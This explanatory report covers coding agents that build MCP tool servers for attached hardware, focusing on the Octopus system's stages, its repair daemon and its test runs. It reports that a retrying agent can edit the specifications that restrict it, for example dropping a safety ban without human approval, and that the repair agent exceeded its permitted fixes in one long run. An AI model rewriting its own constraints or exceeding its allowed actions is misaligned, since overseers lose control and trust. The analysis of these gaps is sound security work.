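# Coding agents that build their own tools for hardware: device discovery, generated tool servers and the security boundary

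## What a tool server is and why connecting a device takes work

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to a computer's shell, its files and often web search, so it can write and run programs. Programmers use coding agents mainly to build and change software, but researchers have also used them to connect hardware. The agent lists the devices attached to a computer, identifies them, and then writes and starts a tool server, which is a program through which other agents can operate the devices. Octopus, a system from MIT and Harvard, is the clearest example of this use. The common standard for tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

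### The agent and its harness

A language model by itself only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code comparison of eleven systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. Suppose a user wants to know which cameras a computer has. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the actions it can take. The model replies with a shell command that lists video devices. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches some limit.

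Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest coding agent in the comparison, is about 100 lines of Python around a single tool, the shell. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. OpenAI's Codex is near the other extreme, with rules about which commands may run, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which is an operating-system restriction on the files, network addresses and devices a process can use.

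Without a sandbox, commands that the model proposes run with the permissions of the user who started the harness. On an ordinary computer, that user can usually install a library, open a camera and leave a program running in the background. A general-purpose coding agent therefore already has most of what it needs to connect a device.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

An agent with a shell could also take a picture by writing a short script for each request, but when the script ends, its connection to the camera closes and the next agent has to work out how to use the camera again. A tool server avoids this repetition because it keeps running and any number of agents can call it. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) defines an MCP server as a standalone program, local or remote, that exposes functions and data to AI systems through a standard interface.

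Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. According to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade outlet @IT, the protocol was created because connecting *n* models to *m* outside systems one pair at a time takes *n* × *m* pieces of software, whereas a shared standard brings the number closer to *n* + *m*. Adoption has been fast, with the July 2026 release announcement reporting close to half a billion downloads a month across the protocol's main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

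An MCP exchange has three participants: the host, the client and the server (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*). The host is the application a person uses, with the language model behind it. The client is the component inside the host that sends and receives protocol messages, and the server gives access to the outside system. The client can launch the server as a process on the same machine and exchange text with it over standard input and output, or the two can communicate over HTTP, in which case the server may be on another computer.

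The client first sends a request named `tools/list`. The server returns its tools, each with a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a JSON Schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the parameters a tool accepts and their types. A callable function declared in this way is a typed tool. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down, the definition of a tool for a camera could look like this:

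```json
{
  "name": "capture_image",
  "description": "Take one still picture with the USB camera",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "width":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 160, "maximum": 1920 },
      "height": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 120, "maximum": 1080 }
    },
    "required": ["width", "height"]
  }
}
```

The harness gives the model this definition. If the model calls the tool to take a picture, the client sends a second kind of request, `tools/call`, with the tool's name and arguments, such as a width of 1280 and a height of 720. Code in the server then opens the camera, reads a frame and returns the image as encoded text with a label for its format. If the call specifies a width of 5000, the server should return an error message in plain words, which the model can read before it tries again.

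The schema specifies the form of a call and, as here, can also limit values to a range. It cannot ensure that the description is accurate or that a call with valid numbers is sensible. Whoever wrote the server also wrote the description, and the model chooses among tools largely based on these descriptions.

Since the revision of July 2026, the protocol has had no sessions, so every request carries all the information the server needs to interpret it. A server that has to keep information between calls, such as which serial port it has opened, returns an identifier, and the model passes that identifier back with the next call. Physical devices complicate this a little, because a motor stays where the last call left it whether or not any message records its position.

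### What the operating system can report about a device

MCP standardizes how clients and servers communicate. It does not specify how to build a server for a particular camera or motor, and whoever builds one must first identify the device.

When someone plugs in a USB device, the operating system reads a short block of data from it called the descriptor. The descriptor contains vendor and product identifiers, often the names of the maker and product as text, and codes for any standard device class the hardware belongs to. The operating system uses this information to choose a driver, the software that turns a general request such as "read a frame" into the signals the device accepts.

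A typical webcam's descriptor places it in the standard video class. The operating system already includes a driver for that class, and a program can query the driver for the resolutions the camera supports. An agent that lists the hardware therefore gets a product name and a working way to take pictures.

A serial port offers much less. It carries bytes in each direction, and their meaning is defined only by the device's firmware and the program its maker intended it to work with. *Octopus Protocol* (Simeon, Wei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a Linux machine that shows only `/dev/ttyACM0`, a USB serial device with a vendor and a product number. The device could be a robotic arm, a sensor board, a 3D printer controller or a student's homemade circuit. The two numbers may not help, because they often identify the communication chip, which is used in many unrelated products. A more capable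 model would not solve this problem, because the available evidence doesn't contain the missing information. Sending commands to see how the device responds is not a good idea either, because a command could make an arm move.

### The work of connecting a device

Onboarding is all the work between plugging in a device and an agent being able to call it. For a small robot arm on a serial port, someone first has to identify the arm and find a driver or library that implements its motors' command format. That library depends on other software, possibly in versions that conflict with those already installed, and the user's account may lack permission to open the port.

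The server's author then has to decide which functions an agent should see and what units they should use. If a tool accepts "40" for a joint, the author needs to make clear whether that means degrees or motor steps. The author also has to write the code behind each function, including a way to prevent two calls from writing to the port at the same time. After that, somebody has to start the server, give its address to the clients that will use it, and keep it working.

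A tool server also needs maintenance. The arm may reappear as `/dev/ttyACM1` after someone unplugs it, and libraries and the protocol change. The July 2026 revision of the protocol removed the opening handshake that earlier servers relied on. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) has since announced a schedule of two releases a year, though deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months. Simeon and colleagues point out that people repeat the engineering for each device and again for each platform.

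Measurements of this effort are scarce. Simeon and colleagues cite one from *Reducing the Barrier to Entry of Complex Robotic Software* (Coleman, Sucan and colleagues, 2014), a study of MoveIt, open-source software that plans the movements of robot arms. Its survey, announced on two mailing lists, drew 105 respondents, with graduate students the largest group. It asked how long they had needed to get from a robot description, a file that lists the robot's rigid parts and joints, to working motion plans in MoveIt's visualizer. The mean was 1.5 hours, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The large spread suggests that some very slow setups raised the mean, as does the fact that 31% of respondents reported 15 minutes or less.

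The figure covers only the middle of the job. It measures the time from having a robot description to getting a picture on a screen, before any motor had to turn. Coleman and colleagues call writing the description a difficult task that takes much trial and error, and respondents wrote that setting up the hardware controllers, which comes afterwards, was hard for non-experts. The figure also relies on estimates from memory by people who had stayed on a mailing list, so it probably leaves out anyone who gave up early.

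Satisfaction fell as the task came closer to the hardware. Of the respondents, 59% rated their experience with MoveIt's graphical setup assistant as "very" or "extremely" positive, but only 28% rated the whole setup, including controllers and sensors, that highly. Simeon and colleagues report the second figure as 28% of users "rating setup positively", which understates satisfaction because another 40% chose "moderately" positive. The survey shows that setting up a robot took many users hours even with a purpose-built assistant, but it did not measure the work of writing tool servers, which did not exist in 2014.

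### Three sources of device interfaces

The oldest way to get an interface is to write it by hand. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this for 22 types of sensor in *IoT-MCP* and tested the system on six families of microcontrollers, the small computers inside such devices. Each of their servers handles one sensor function. When a user asks for the temperature, the server produces a short JSON command with the name of a reading, a duration and an interval between readings. An intermediate program gives the command an identifier and holds it if the microcontroller has lost its network connection. Software on the microcontroller takes the reading and returns it with a timestamp, the identifier and the sensor's name.

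Yang and colleagues ran 114 basic tasks ten times each with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every run succeeded, with an average response time of 205 milliseconds. Results were worse when GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3 called the same servers. Yang and colleagues report decreases of 84% and 77% but describe the decrease as modest, so these figures are presumably the success rates that remained. Hand-written servers can evidently be very reliable with a suitable model, but people have to settle the commands and reply formats in advance, and do the same kind of work again for any sensor outside the supported list.

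A program can also generate tools from an existing description of a system's functions, provided that a manufacturer or programmer has written it in a form that software can process. AutoMCP does this for web interfaces, and the Model Hardware Standard also starts from a written description. The translation may be quick, but writing the description can be slow where the demands on it are high. Simeon and colleagues estimate that each specification takes roughly a week to write for Termite-2, an earlier system that derives device drivers from formal models. Any mistake in the description also carries over into the tools.

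Octopus takes a newer approach, in which an agent generates the interface from what the operating system shows about the device. Nobody supplies an interface specification, so the agent has to infer what the device can do before it can write any tool definitions. This approach removes the most manual work, but it adds a way to fail, because the generated code can be correct for a different device from the one connected. SensorMCP, which automatically builds tools for smart cameras, is similar but starts after someone has connected the camera.

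### Security boundaries

When a person asks an agent for a picture, the agent calls a tool server, and the server opens the camera. The operating system allows this after checking that the account that started the server has permission to use the camera. It does not check whether this agent should get a picture on this person's behalf, and it has no information about either of them.

Errico and colleagues note that MCP specifies how the parties communicate but does not itself enforce authentication or access control. Its specification does require servers to validate inputs and control access, and it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. These provisions take effect only if the people who write servers and host applications implement them in code. When an agent writes the server, the agent has to implement the provisions that apply to servers.

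According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic's engineers first designed the protocol for one application communicating with one server process on the same machine. The omission mattered less in that setting than over a network, where the caller could be anyone who can reach the server's address. The July 2026 revision makes it easier to add a check for network calls. HTTP requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway in front of the server can refuse a call before any of the server's code runs.

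A security boundary is the point where a person or program checks one party's authority before that party acts on another's behalf. In the camera example, before the server opens the device, a person or program checks whether this caller may take this picture.

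## Octopus: how a coding agent finds devices and writes a server for them

Octopus began as a three-person project for an MIT course in spring 2026. The goal was to let people plug in a device, run one command and get a working tool server. The software contains English instructions for a coding agent and a short program that runs the agent. It includes no ready-made code for operating any particular device, so the agent writes that code on the user's own machine.

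Simeon and colleagues have since made Octopus smaller. An early version of their May 2026 paper, *The Coding Agent Is the Software*, gives 1,055 lines of Python for the program that runs the agent and about 1,300 lines for the five main instruction documents. The revised version gives 724 lines for the program and 365 for the documents.

### What the system needs

The user must physically set up the hardware. The computer needs an operating system that lists its hardware in the usual way, an ordinary user account with a shell, and network access to a language model and to package registries, the public servers where programmers download libraries.

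Octopus doesn't need a software development kit (SDK) from the device's manufacturer, a machine-readable list of the device's commands, or an interface in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software. The agent may still download a public library once it has identified the device, and choosing the right library is part of its task. For a popular device, much of the code that operates the hardware may come from such a library, and the agent writes the layer between that code and MCP.

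Simeon and colleagues also state that Octopus does not check each call before it runs, prove that the generated code is correct, or keep different users' access separate.

### The formula

The authors summarize the design in one line:

*I* = *A*(*S*, *P*)

*P* is the platform: the computer with its operating system, installed software and attached devices. *S* is the set of specifications, prose documents that each describe what one stage of onboarding must achieve. *A* is the coding agent, both harness and model. *I* is the resulting infrastructure, including the server's code, libraries, configuration files and running process.

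Only *S* has to be copied from one machine to another. If a user moves from a Linux computer to a Mac, the specifications stay the same and the agent writes different code. The user can also replace *A* without changing *S*, because the harness and the model are each set by one line in a configuration file.

The example configuration in Octopus' *Design Philosophy* uses a harness named Pi. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi was the only harness in their comparison whose developers reject MCP outright in its documentation, where they recommend command-line tools with written instructions instead. Pi can still be used here because the agent inside it only has to write an MCP server, which other agents call.

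The same inputs to the formula can produce different outputs, even though it looks like a mathematical function. *Octopus* (Simeon, Wei and Fan, 2026) lists this among the system's limitations, noting that two installations on the same hardware can produce slightly different servers. Changing the model has a larger effect. The paper reports that one model named a robot arm tool `arm_set_joint_angle`, while another named it `so_arm101_arm_set_joint_angle`, and the parameters can differ too. An agent can cope with this by asking the server for its current tools, but a script that contains the old name would stop working.

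The formula also leaves out the public internet. The agent searches the web to identify devices and downloads libraries to operate them, so *I* can change if a manual disappears or a library changes, even if *S* and *P* stay the same.

### From a USB descriptor to a callable tool

Onboarding has five stages, which the agent carries out in order. Simeon, Fan and Wei (2026), in *The coding agent is the software*, give the file that each one produces:

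| Stage | Input besides its own specification | Output |
|---|---|---|
| PROBE | The computer itself | `probe/output.json`, a list of the hardware the agent found |
| IDENTIFY | The list from PROBE | `identify/output.json`, the devices with their identities and capabilities |
| INTERFACE | The devices from IDENTIFY | `interface/output.json`, the typed tool definitions |
| SERVE | The definitions from INTERFACE | `serve/server.py`, the server's code |
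| DEPLOY | The code from SERVE | A running server, with connection settings and a launcher |

Suppose the user has attached a Microsoft LifeCam Studio, the webcam in the authors' tests, to a Linux computer.

In the PROBE stage, the agent lists everything the operating system reports, using only programs already on the machine. On Linux, it might list USB devices with `lsusb`. It also looks for serial ports, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, and the pins and low-speed connections that small computers use for sensors. The search is deliberately wide because later stages can drop what nobody needs. The agent labels other machines on the network as context so a printer in the next room doesn't become a tool. The webcam's entry contains the information from its USB descriptor.

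In IDENTIFY, the agent identifies each entry from its descriptor, driver and identifiers, and can search the web for combinations of these clues. The rule is to identify the whole product, not just its communication chip. For each device, the agent records an identity, a list of capabilities, a confidence score and the method it used. The LifeCam is easy to identify, and in the run that Simeon and colleagues describe, the agent recorded the method as `descriptor_driver` and the confidence as 1.0.

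The score is the agent's own estimate, and Octopus doesn't report how often guesses with a given score are right. The agent can give a wrong guess a score of 1.0. The recorded method is more useful for checking the result, because a person can go back to the descriptor and compare.

IDENTIFY also prohibits generic capabilities such as sending raw bytes to a port or running arbitrary commands. A tool that sends raw bytes could have a valid schema and still let the caller issue any command the device accepts. The calling agent would also need to know the device's command format, which is knowledge the server is supposed to contain.

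In INTERFACE, the agent turns the capabilities into typed tools and must keep the capability names from IDENTIFY exactly. The number of tools is limited, and in May the target was about 24. For the webcam, one example is `lifecam_studio_capture_image`, which takes the image format as its parameter. Each definition also includes hints for the code the agent writes next.

In SERVE, the agent writes the whole server as one Python file, typically 470 to 610 lines long in May. It uses FastMCP, a library that turns Python functions into MCP tools. Every function has to operate real hardware, so placeholders are not allowed. The specifications also contain practical rules that a reviewer might otherwise check by hand. The server must prevent two calls from using the same connection at once, release the camera after each picture and log every call. Without the logging, the webcam function could look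 like this:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def lifecam_studio_capture_image(format: Literal["png", "jpg"]) -> str:
    """Take one still picture and return the path of the saved file."""
    with camera_lock:
        camera = cv2.VideoCapture(0)
        try:
            ok, frame = camera.read()
        finally:
            camera.release()
    if not ok:
        raise RuntimeError("The camera returned no picture.")
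    path = f"/tmp/capture.{format}"
    cv2.imwrite(path, frame)
    return path
```

`cv2` is OpenCV, a public library for working with images. The lock makes a second caller wait until the first has finished, and the release lets other programs use the camera between pictures.

In DEPLOY, the agent installs the libraries, checks the file's syntax and chooses a network port. It writes the settings that a client such as Claude Desktop needs and a script for restarting the server, then starts the server, which keeps running after the agent finishes. The syntax check only shows that Python can parse the file. A function can still fail on its first call because a library is broken or the camera has a different number.

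If the installation succeeds, another agent can now request the server's tools and take a picture. The server runs as ordinary Python and doesn't use a language model during the call. In May, Simeon and colleagues put the whole installation at about 25 minutes. In the revised paper's tests on a workstation, the five stages took a median of under five minutes.

### The orchestrator

The orchestrator is a 724-line Python program that runs the agent. For each stage, it assembles a prompt from the specification, starts the agent and checks for the output file. It moves on if the file exists and tries again if not. Each attempt and each stage has a limit, and onboarding stops when a stage reaches its limit. Simeon and colleagues count 2,921 lines in the whole human-written core, which has no device database and no separate code for different operating systems.

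The orchestrator is designed not to check the content of the output. Octopus describes a slightly stricter test, in which the file must be "present and well-formed", but a well-formed file that identifies the wrong device would still pass. The required formats appear only as text in the specifications, and the next agent has to notice if the previous one ignored them.

Octopus defends this approach by comparing prompts with the code they replace. A program that summarizes server logs might need 200 lines of pattern matching and stop working when the log format changes, while a 20-line prompt can handle the new format. For physical safety, however, Octopus requires temperature and voltage limits to be ordinary code in the generated server, because model calls are too slow and unreliable to enforce them.

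But someone has to think of those limits. Simeon and colleagues explain that Octopus generates code to control a device but doesn't devise protections for it, so the system will have a thermal cutoff only if a specification includes one.

#### What each stage can see

The agent starts every stage with a fresh conversation. It gets the specification for that stage and the output of the stage before, and can also inspect the computer. The authors write this as

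*o*ᵢ = *A*(*s*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ₋₁, *P*)

where *s*ᵢ is the specification for stage *i*, *o*ᵢ is its output and *o*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous output. For INTERFACE, *o*ᵢ₋₁ is the file from IDENTIFY. The agent doesn't get the original list from PROBE.

This rule keeps the amount of text the model has to process small, however many stages there are. It also lets a user rerun one stage without repeating the earlier ones, and the files record what information each stage received. But mistakes carry forward. If the agent leaves out the webcam during IDENTIFY, the file it receives for INTERFACE won't mention it. The agent could still find the webcam by inspecting the computer, but it would have to redo an earlier stage's work.

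#### Retries that can change the specification

The first prompt contains the text of the specification. If that attempt fails, the next prompt instead gives the location of the specification file and includes the end of the failed attempt's log. The agent may then edit the specification if it decides that a defect there caused the failure. For example, if the specification required a program that doesn't exist on the user's system, the agent could replace that requirement and continue, and later attempts on the same machine would use the corrected text.

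The orchestrator uses version control to detect such edits and writes them to the log. The Octopus paper doesn't describe a step in which a person approves them. The specifications also contain the rules that restrict the agent, so an agent that had trouble producing a proper tool for a serial device could, in principle, remove the ban on raw-byte tools and then produce a file that the orchestrator accepts. A person could find the change in the log afterwards, but the server might already be running.

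### When the operating system does not reveal enough

Simeon and colleagues define semantic observability as how much the available evidence reveals about what a device is and what it can do. This evidence includes public documentation and what the operating system reports. They sort hardware into three tiers by how much a person has to tell the agent.

The webcam is in the first tier, where a person doesn't have to tell the agent anything. The second tier covers devices that the operating system can't identify but that have public documentation. The paper's example is the SO-ARM101, a small six-jointed robot arm that connects through a USB serial chip. Once the agent has the arm's name, it can look up the motors, their command format and a suitable library.

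In practice, Octopus gave the agent more than a name. It also supplied a device profile, a prose description of one device, which included facts about the particular arm used in the test. One motor was disabled, the motors had new identification numbers after a swap, and one joint needed rest periods because it got hot. No public manual could contain this information. Octopus acknowledges that the profile went beyond the name-only ideal, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would do with the name alone.

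A profile also can't make the agent report an arm that isn't there. The agent may identify the SO-ARM101 only if PROBE finds one of two serial chips and the surrounding data also includes the name of the arm, its motors or LeRobot, an open-source robotics project. Otherwise, the agent must record the device as unknown.

The second clue is necessary because the chip's number is weak evidence. One of the two accepted numbers is `1a86:7523`, which ZeroClaw's *Hardware subsystem*, the documentation for another agent program that controls hardware, lists as an ESP32, a common microcontroller. The arm's chip doesn't supply the arm's name, so the second clue may have to come from software or calibration files already on the computer. On a new computer, the agent might therefore fail to recognize the arm even with the profile available.

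The third tier covers devices with no public documentation. Octopus's example is a rail that moves a camera along two axes, built in-house with custom microcontroller software. An agent can't look up a one-off device by name, so the profile describes what the rail is, how to address it, which commands it accepts and what range of movement is safe. The agent used this profile to write three tools: `rail_move_x`, `rail_move_y` and `rail_home`.

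According to the Octopus paper, the person writes only sentences in every tier, and nobody writes integration code. This saves real work, but the rail's profile contains much of what a programmer would put in a hand-written interface, and someone still had to know every command and its safe range. The agent wrote the schemas and the code and handled the deployment. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't count devices with profiles as evidence that an agent can discover hardware without help.

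*Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether an agent could also write the profiles. It tested agents on programming tasks for real microcontrollers with no extra notes, notes from a language model, or notes from human experts. The model-written notes helped inconsistently and sometimes made results worse, often by reinforcing wrong assumptions about the platform. The study did not test Octopus profiles, but a profile also consists of notes about hardware, and a mistake in one could make a motor move too far.

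A future goal for Octopus is for the agent to ask the user a single question when the evidence doesn't settle what a device is. Currently, none of the five stages asks the user anything.

Octopus has two optional steps after DEPLOY, meant for its own demonstration hardware. In PERCEIVE, the agent selects a camera that can see the other devices. In ARM, it moves the robot arm to test the generated tools and rewrites any that don't work. Octopus calls these steps a "messy compromise" and says that "hardware-agnostic" was always an aspiration. The main tests ran with both steps turned off.

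### Hardware that the method does not suit

Simeon and colleagues name four kinds of hardware they don't expect the method to handle. One is hardware without public documentation, although the camera rail suggests a person's description can make up for this. Another is hardware whose SDK is available only under a restrictive license. The agent can't download such an SDK by itself, and a description of the device would not replace it.

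Octopus also excludes devices that need kernel-mode drivers, which run inside the core of the operating system. Installing such a driver normally takes administrator rights, but Octopus assumes an ordinary account. A mistake in the driver can also crash the whole computer.

The last kind of device has strict timing requirements. The Octopus paper describes Python and MCP as adequate for a teaching arm but not for the controller that keeps a four-legged robot balanced, which has to correct the legs many times a second without missing a deadline. Better generated code wouldn't solve this as long as each correction depended on a tool call.

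### WATCH and HEAL

After deployment, a background process called the repair daemon keeps checking the server. In the WATCH stage, an agent reads the server's log and writes a health report in a fixed format. If the system has a camera for observing the hardware, the agent also gets the current picture, the previous one and a running text summary.

The camera can reveal faults that don't appear in the log. If the server tells the arm's gripper to close and receives no error, the log looks normal, but a picture may show the gripper still open. Without a camera, the agent has to record that it couldn't observe the hardware's physical state.

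When the report describes a problem, an agent in the HEAL stage receives the report and the server's code. Its specification lists five kinds of fault and the repair for each:

| Fault | Permitted repair |
|---|---|
| Missing library | Install it |
| Broken tool | Rewrite the function |
| Corrupted file | Repair the syntax |
| Stopped server | Restart it with the launcher from DEPLOY |
| Device at a new address | Leave the code alone and start a new discovery |

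The last entry applies when a serial device gets a new address after someone reconnects it. Every call then fails even though the functions are correct, and an agent that saw only the errors might rewrite working code. Octopus instead runs PROBE and IDENTIFY again and updates the running server, without repeating SERVE and DEPLOY.

Under HEAL's general rules, the agent must back up a file before changing it, check the syntax afterwards and never delete a tool. If a fault is not on the list, the agent is supposed to report a failure so that a person can deal with it. The daemon can restart a stopped server without calling an agent.

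The permission to rewrite a broken tool is much broader than the others. A new version of an arm function could use different units or a higher speed and still pass a syntax check. Simeon and colleagues don't describe any separate program that enforces the list, and in a long run on the robot arm the agent went well beyond it.

### How much of the design is new

Simeon and colleagues claim that no earlier system combined all the stages, from finding a device to maintaining a running server for it, though they don't claim to have invented any single stage. They also write that Octopus is, to their knowledge, the only system whose device-specific input is the visible device itself.

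Other systems have similar parts. ZeroClaw's *Hardware Peripherals Design* describes an agent program that detects circuit boards by their USB numbers and can load new software onto them. The program relies on a table of known boards, so someone has to add each new board to it. According to *LAP* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to laboratory equipment, a chemistry system called Coscientist uses GPT-4 and learns how to control an instrument by reading the manufacturer's documentation while running.

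Generating the tools isn't new either. *RoboNeuron* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) derives tools for agents from ROS message definitions, so it needs a robot that already works with ROS. AgentOptics, the system in *Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control* (2026), comes closer to SERVE. A language model turned existing control code for an optical instrument into an MCP server, which changed a wavelength setting on the real instrument and read it back. The existing code already handled the hard part of communicating with the instrument.

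*DS2Agent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a component's datasheet, the technical document its manufacturer publishes, into an agent that can answer questions about the component and help write its driver. The system can also check its information against a real device, but someone has to choose the component and provide the datasheet first.

None of these systems covers everything from discovery to repair, so the claim about the combination holds up against them. The claim about the input fits the webcam, because nobody gave the agent specific information about it, though the agent could rely on a standard that camera makers and operating systems already shared. The claim doesn't fit the robot arm or the rail as tested, because a person had written profiles for both.

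*LoopHIL* (2026), a harness that agents use to develop wireless links on real hardware, is a closer comparison for devices with profiles. It describes each device with a profile and a driver, and a new device can be added without changing the agent or its tasks. Octopus also needs the profile, but its agent finds or writes the code that operates the device.

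## Octopus: what the test runs showed

The main evidence for Octopus comes from five consecutive runs on one Ubuntu Linux workstation with the LifeCam webcam plugged in. The agent used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model and had no device profile. All five runs finished without a retry, in 204 to 308 seconds, with a median of 268.

| Run | Tools generated | Details reported for this run |
|---|---|---|
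| 1 | 10 | Working tools for four of eight devices; two tools took the same picture by different routes |
| 2 | 6 | – |
| 3 | 5 | – |
| 4 | 12 | The agent left out the camera, and the repair daemon restored it |
| 5 | 13 | The repair daemon started a new discovery |

Five successes in a row suggest that Octopus usually finishes on this machine, but five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. A system that finished only 55% of its runs would still complete all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The runs also used the same computer, camera and model. The developers carried out all the tests themselves, so there is no independent replication, and they warn that the provider could change the model before anyone tries to repeat the work.

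Under five minutes is fast, but the study also didn't time a programmer doing the same job, with or without a coding agent. The MoveIt survey doesn't provide a baseline because it measured a different task. The times could be close for a webcam, since a programmer who knows OpenCV needs only a few lines of code to take a picture. The agent probably saves more time on the rest of the job, such as the server, the client settings and the tools for other devices, but nobody has measured how much.

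### What counted as success

A run counted as successful if all five stages finished and the new server answered `tools/list`. A server can answer that request without accessing any hardware, because the reply contains only the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. The Model Context Protocol also allows the list to be empty. If a camera doesn't open, the failure appears only in the reply to `tools/call`, where a field marks the result as an error.

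This difference mattered in one deployment on the workstation. The agent installed OpenCV, the server started and listed its tools, and the harness's checks of the installation and the schemas passed. But every camera tool failed because the installed library lacked the function that opens a camera.

The repair daemon detected the fault 13 seconds after it began monitoring. The agent read the error in the server's log and named the three affected tools. It suspected a conflict between two builds of OpenCV, the full one and a "headless" one that can't display windows. It reinstalled the headless build and restarted the server, and the next call produced a picture. The repair took 58 seconds from detection, with no human help.

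This is a good result for the daemon, but it depended on the error reaching the log. A broken tool that nobody has called leaves no error there. Calling every tool once before declaring success would catch more faults. That is easy for a camera, but a test call to a motor moves something, so somebody would first have to decide which movements are safe.

For the camera, the developers went beyond their own criterion. They called its tools from a separate client and received 1920 × 1080 pixel pictures. They note that a tool could return a valid picture that is entirely black, so their better evidence is that an agent in the WATCH stage later described what the pictures showed.

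Across the five runs, the agent generated 46 tools, all with an input schema of the required type. This requirement is weak, because a schema can meet it and still accept any arguments. Two other results are more informative: no tool addressed a device that PROBE hadn't found, and none let a caller send raw bytes or run arbitrary commands. The agent followed these rules every time, although they exist only as sentences in the specifications.

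But it kept to them on a machine that no one was attacking. The study includes no security test, such as calling the tools without permission or plugging in a device whose descriptor contains misleading text.

### How much of the hardware the agent covered

Before the runs, the developers listed eight devices on the workstation that they considered suitable for onboarding. In run 1, PROBE returned 154 entries, including serial ports, nearby Wi-Fi networks and files that Linux presents as disks. The agent kept nine of these entries and wrote ten tools. It produced at least one working tool for four of the eight listed devices (50%).

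The developers also report a figure of 67%, or four of six, which excludes the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi interfaces because the agent had classified them as infrastructure in IDENTIFY. This means the agent's own decision shortens the list it is scored against. It is also not obvious that a Wi-Fi tool is out of scope, since in May Simeon and colleagues used `wifi_scan()` as an example of the tools Octopus generates. The 50% figure is safer because the list of eight was fixed in advance.

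The agent failed to record the storage devices. It had recorded storage devices on a Raspberry Pi under the same specifications, so the specifications did not exclude them.

The coverage figure is also for run 1 alone. The agent wrote only six tools in run 2 and five in run 3, so it may have covered fewer devices in those runs, though a few tools can cover several devices.

### The missing camera in run 4

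According to the revised paper, three capabilities appeared in every run: taking a picture, playing sound and recording sound. Yet its account of repairs describes a fault in run 4, when the agent omitted the camera in INTERFACE. The daemon wrongly classified the fault as a device that had moved to a new address, but running discovery again was still a suitable repair. The daemon reran PROBE and IDENTIFY, and added a camera tool to the running server 355 seconds after detecting the problem.

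Both statements can be true if "every run" refers to the servers after repair. But then the camera result depends on both the pipeline and the daemon, while the run times cover only the pipeline. When run 4 counted as finished, its server had no tool for the webcam the developers had attached for the test. Restoring it took longer than the slowest of the five onboarding runs.

Run 4 is also hard to reconcile with one of the paper's main conclusions. The developers write that code generation never failed in these runs and that the failures that mattered were in identifying devices. But the agent identified the webcam correctly all five times. In run 4 it lost the camera at the next stage, and in the OpenCV case the fault arose during installation. Neither fault came from identification, although that may well be the harder problem for an obscure serial device.

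A short check in ordinary code could have caught the omission. Since the agent must copy capability names unchanged from IDENTIFY to INTERFACE, the orchestrator could compare the two files and ask for a reason wherever a capability has no tool. Octopus leaves out such checks by design, which in this case let an incomplete server pass.

### Runs on other computers

The developers also ran the same specifications once each on a MacBook, a Raspberry Pi and a Windows computer, with the same model of webcam attached. All three runs finished, though the Pi and the MacBook each needed a retry. One run per machine shows that onboarding is possible there but is very little evidence of how often it would work.

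The paper counts Windows as a separate family of operating systems, but on the Windows computer the agent worked inside WSL2, a Windows feature that runs Linux. The agent was therefore working in Linux on three of the four computers. The Windows run still tested a different route to the webcam, because the USB data reached Linux over a network connection inside the computer, but it didn't test whether the agent can build a server for Windows itself.

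The MacBook is the most informative case because a program written only for Linux could have passed on the other three computers but would have failed there. The agent listed the hardware with Apple's `system_profiler` and `ioreg` instead of `lsusb`, used Apple's sound system instead of the Linux one, and found serial ports under their macOS names. None of these names appears in the specifications, so the agent must have supplied the platform knowledge itself.

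This supports the claim that the specifications are portable, at least between well-known systems. macOS has a lot of public documentation, and a language model has probably seen much of it in training. An industrial computer with an unusual operating system would be a harder test.

The tools also varied with the hardware. On the Raspberry Pi, the agent wrote tools for the board's general-purpose pins, which the specifications don't describe. On the MacBook, it wrote display tools. The paper also says that audio tools appeared only on the MacBook, which contradicts its statement that sound playback and recording appeared in every run on the workstation. Perhaps the developers meant to compare only the three computers that had one run each.

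### Reviewing an interface that changes

The agent identified the webcam and the audio controller the same way in all five workstation runs, and it did not make up any devices. Much else varied between runs. The agent chose different libraries for the same work, and the 46 tools had 41 different names.

Those numbers mean that even the common tools changed names. If the tools for taking a picture, playing sound and recording sound had each kept one name throughout, each name would have occurred five times, and the 46 tools could have had at most 34 different names (46 − 3 × 4).

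The developers consider this variation harmless to agents, which can request the current list of tools. But it is a problem for a person who has reviewed the tools or written a rule such as "this agent may take pictures but may not record sound". If the next installation renames the recording tool, the old rule may no longer apply to it.

A common precaution is pinning, in which the client stores a tool's definition when the user approves it, often as a hash (a short code that changes whenever the text changes). If the definition later changes, the client prompts the user to approve it again.

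In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) counted the new approvals this would require for ordinary MCP servers. They compared 604 releases of 39 public server packages, looking at tools present both before and after an update. Pinning the input schemas would have required 1,197 new approvals, and pinning the descriptions as well would have required 2,004. Their own rule would have required 645, because it calls for a new approval only if the new schema might let the caller do something the old one didn't.

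Octopus would gain little from the more selective rule. All the rules that Ameur and colleagues tested require review of every added tool, and after a fresh Octopus installation almost every tool counts as added because it has a new name. Somebody would have to review nearly the whole interface again, even if it did the same things as before.

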